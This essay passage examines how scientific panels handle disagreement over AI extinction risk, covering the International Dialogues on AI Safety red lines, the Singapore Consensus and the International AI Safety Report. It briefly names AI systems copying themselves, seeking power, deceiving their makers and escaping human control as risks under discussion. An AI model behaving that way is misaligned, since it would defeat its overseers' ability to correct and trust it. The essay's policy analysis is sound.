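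Some scientists have issued joint statements outside any government process. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between mainly Western and Chinese scientists, began in Britain in October 2023. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao were among those who signed a statement calling for red lines, but LeCun and Ng did not sign it. The red lines would bar AI systems from copying or improving themselves without explicit human approval, seeking power, helping to build weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks on their own or consistently deceiving their makers.

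The first edition of the Singapore Consensus, which came out of a conference in April 2025, covered research priorities for assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. LeCun and Ng were not among its contributors. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026) lists more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and of the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. LeCun, Ng and Li are absent, but Sara Hooker, one of the sceptics, is on the list. By Goldman's reasoning, her participation is more informative to a legislator than Bengio's, because Bengio would have been expected to take part.

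People can agree on what to study while expecting different answers. The 2026 contributors added a fourth priority, society's resilience to AI failures, which Narayanan and Kapoor have long recommended. They also accepted that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, as LeCun says of the Hugging Face attack, but concluded that developers need stronger incentives and accountability to use those methods.

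In September 2026 Hinton and Bengio joined Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others in a paper on an intelligence explosion, in which AI would speed up its own improvement until it far surpassed human researchers. LeCun expects AI to keep advancing gradually, so he could hardly have signed it. The paper is evidence that people at rival companies share this worry, but weaker evidence of how common the worry is among researchers.

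### Whether scientists should aim for consensus

In "Masking Disagreement among Experts" (2006), the philosopher John Beatty examined a group of scientists who had to decide the largest acceptable dose of radiation. They disagreed about the danger and had to weigh being honest about this against the authority they would gain by appearing united. Beatty concluded that experts may publicly endorse a position as a group without each of them believing it. A consensus can therefore be a poor guide to what each expert thinks.

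The climate panel's sea-level projections show how this can affect estimates of extreme outcomes. In 2007 the IPCC projected that sea levels would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. That range left out any future acceleration in the flow of the ice sheets, because scientists did not understand it well enough to agree on a figure. The report stated this, but a reader who saw only the range could take 59 centimetres as a ceiling. Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues objected in *Science* that year that the pursuit of consensus had played down the uncertainties that mattered most to policy. In 2013 the IPCC included faster ice flow, and its upper figure for a world of high emissions rose to 98 centimetres by 2100. The omitted part was the most important one for a city planning a sea wall. An assessment of AI that left out extinction because scientists could not agree on its likelihood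 would have the same flaw.

Suppose an AI panel were divided equally between the two groups in the earlier example, who put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent and 0.1 per cent. All its members could sign a sentence calling the risk low but worth attention, yet they would be evenly split on whether to take the $200 billion precaution. The minister who had to decide could not learn of this split from the agreed sentence.

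Negotiating governments, however, need a common starting point. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) argued from the history of climate policy that a shared understanding of the science is an important first step towards collective action. Without one, each delegation can selectively cite its own scientists. Published dissents carry a similar risk, since a minister who dislikes a finding can quote the dissent. The dissent experiment described earlier also suggests that even modest disagreement can reduce public support for a policy.

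A joint assessment can be useful without claiming certainty. In 1990 the IPCC's first report estimated that scientists would probably need at least another decade to detect the enhanced greenhouse effect unequivocally in observations. Governments still adopted the UN climate convention two years later, although it set no binding limits on emissions. The report had given them an agreed account of what scientists did not yet know.

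While the UN was designing its panel, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed a compromise that combined notes of dissent with an advisory council that could amend or approve the text by a two-thirds majority if consensus failed. The compromise would probably not work for extinction risk. If the council were as evenly divided as the researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey, neither side could change a sentence about the size of the risk. The drafters' wording would stand unless one side blocked the whole report, so whoever chose the drafters would have most of the influence.

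A panel whose members disagree would do better to publish the spread of their estimates, with their reasons, than to take a vote or write a vague sentence. Narayanan and Kapoor might object that this presents guesses as data. The panel could partly address this objection by letting members decline to give a number and counting how many did.

### What governments have done with the assessments

Before the 2025 edition came out, the UK government (2025) sent a copy to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, and predicted it would become an important resource for policymakers. The British and French ministers who wrote its foreword expected it to shape discussion at the Paris AI summit that February. There, US vice-president J. D. Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety. Neither the United States nor Britain, which had paid for the report's secretariat, signed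 the final declaration.

The Australian Government's *International AI safety report 2025* (2025) highlighted the country's panel member and other contributors, but later that year the government decided to rely mostly on existing laws. The assessment had more visible influence in California, where Li's expert group cited it in the report on which Wiener based SB 53. Bommasani, one of that group's lead writers, had also helped write the assessment, so he may have brought its ideas to the group. At the UN launch, António Guterres went beyond the panel's remit by telling governments, "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). His office entitles him to do so, but listeners could easily have mistaken his words for the scientists' advice.

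News outlets have emphasized different parts of the assessments. Computer Weekly opened its story on the interim report with the experts' disagreement about some of the biggest risks, while the Associated Press opened its story on the 2025 edition with a list of extreme dangers.

Critics have objected to the scope and politics of these bodies. Carnegie thought the British-led project had achieved a lot quickly, but criticised its narrow scope, limited range of participants and short mandate. The United States nominated a Commerce Department official in 2025 but is not among the 29 countries on the 2026 panel, although its government is best placed to regulate the American companies that build most of the leading models.

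The obvious objection to Bengio chairing both assessments is that he also campaigns for companies to stop building more capable systems. The 2026 edition lists several promising research directions, including AI that predicts without acting as an agent, which is the main project of his nonprofit, LawZero. The contributors' page gives his affiliation, as the rules on disclosing interests require. The text is more cautious than his own statements. It gives no probability of catastrophe and states that current AI systems pose no immediate risk of loss of control. Supporters of the precaution view and of the evidence-first view both took part. Hinton and Russell were advisers, but so was Narayanan, and Kapoor and Bommasani were among the writers.

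No similarly prominent scientist represented the view that was set aside. LeCun, Ng and Li are not listed as contributors to either full edition or as members of the UN panel. They may have declined to take part, but readers who share their doubts will reasonably ask who argued for that view.

### What would show that an assessment had narrowed the split

Milder wording in the International AI Safety Report would be weak evidence that experts' views had moved closer together, as the change between the 2025 and 2026 editions shows. Bengio could instead privately ask every panel member and writer, before and after drafting, to estimate the chance of losing control of AI by a stated date. Suppose the middle half of the answers ran from 0.1 to 20 per cent at first and from 1 to 10 per cent at the end. If the same people answered both times, their views would have moved closer together. But the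 range could also have narrowed because several of the most worried members left in between.

The writers could ask each side in advance which finding would change its estimate, and the next edition could report whether anyone had found it. This would mean little unless the panel included LeCun, Ng, or scientists who share their views. The writers could start with the three conditions for loss of control named in the 2026 edition: sufficient abilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and an environment that gives the AI the opportunity. LeCun doubts the first two, while Ng trusts engineers to manage the last two, so experiments on each condition would test one or both men's arguments.

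Eight weeks of discussion in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration barely moved the sceptics, which suggests that any narrowing of disagreement would be slow. If Ng and Bengio cited the same passage about loss of control before the same committee, that would be a clearer sign of narrowing than a small shift in the median, even if they recommended different laws.
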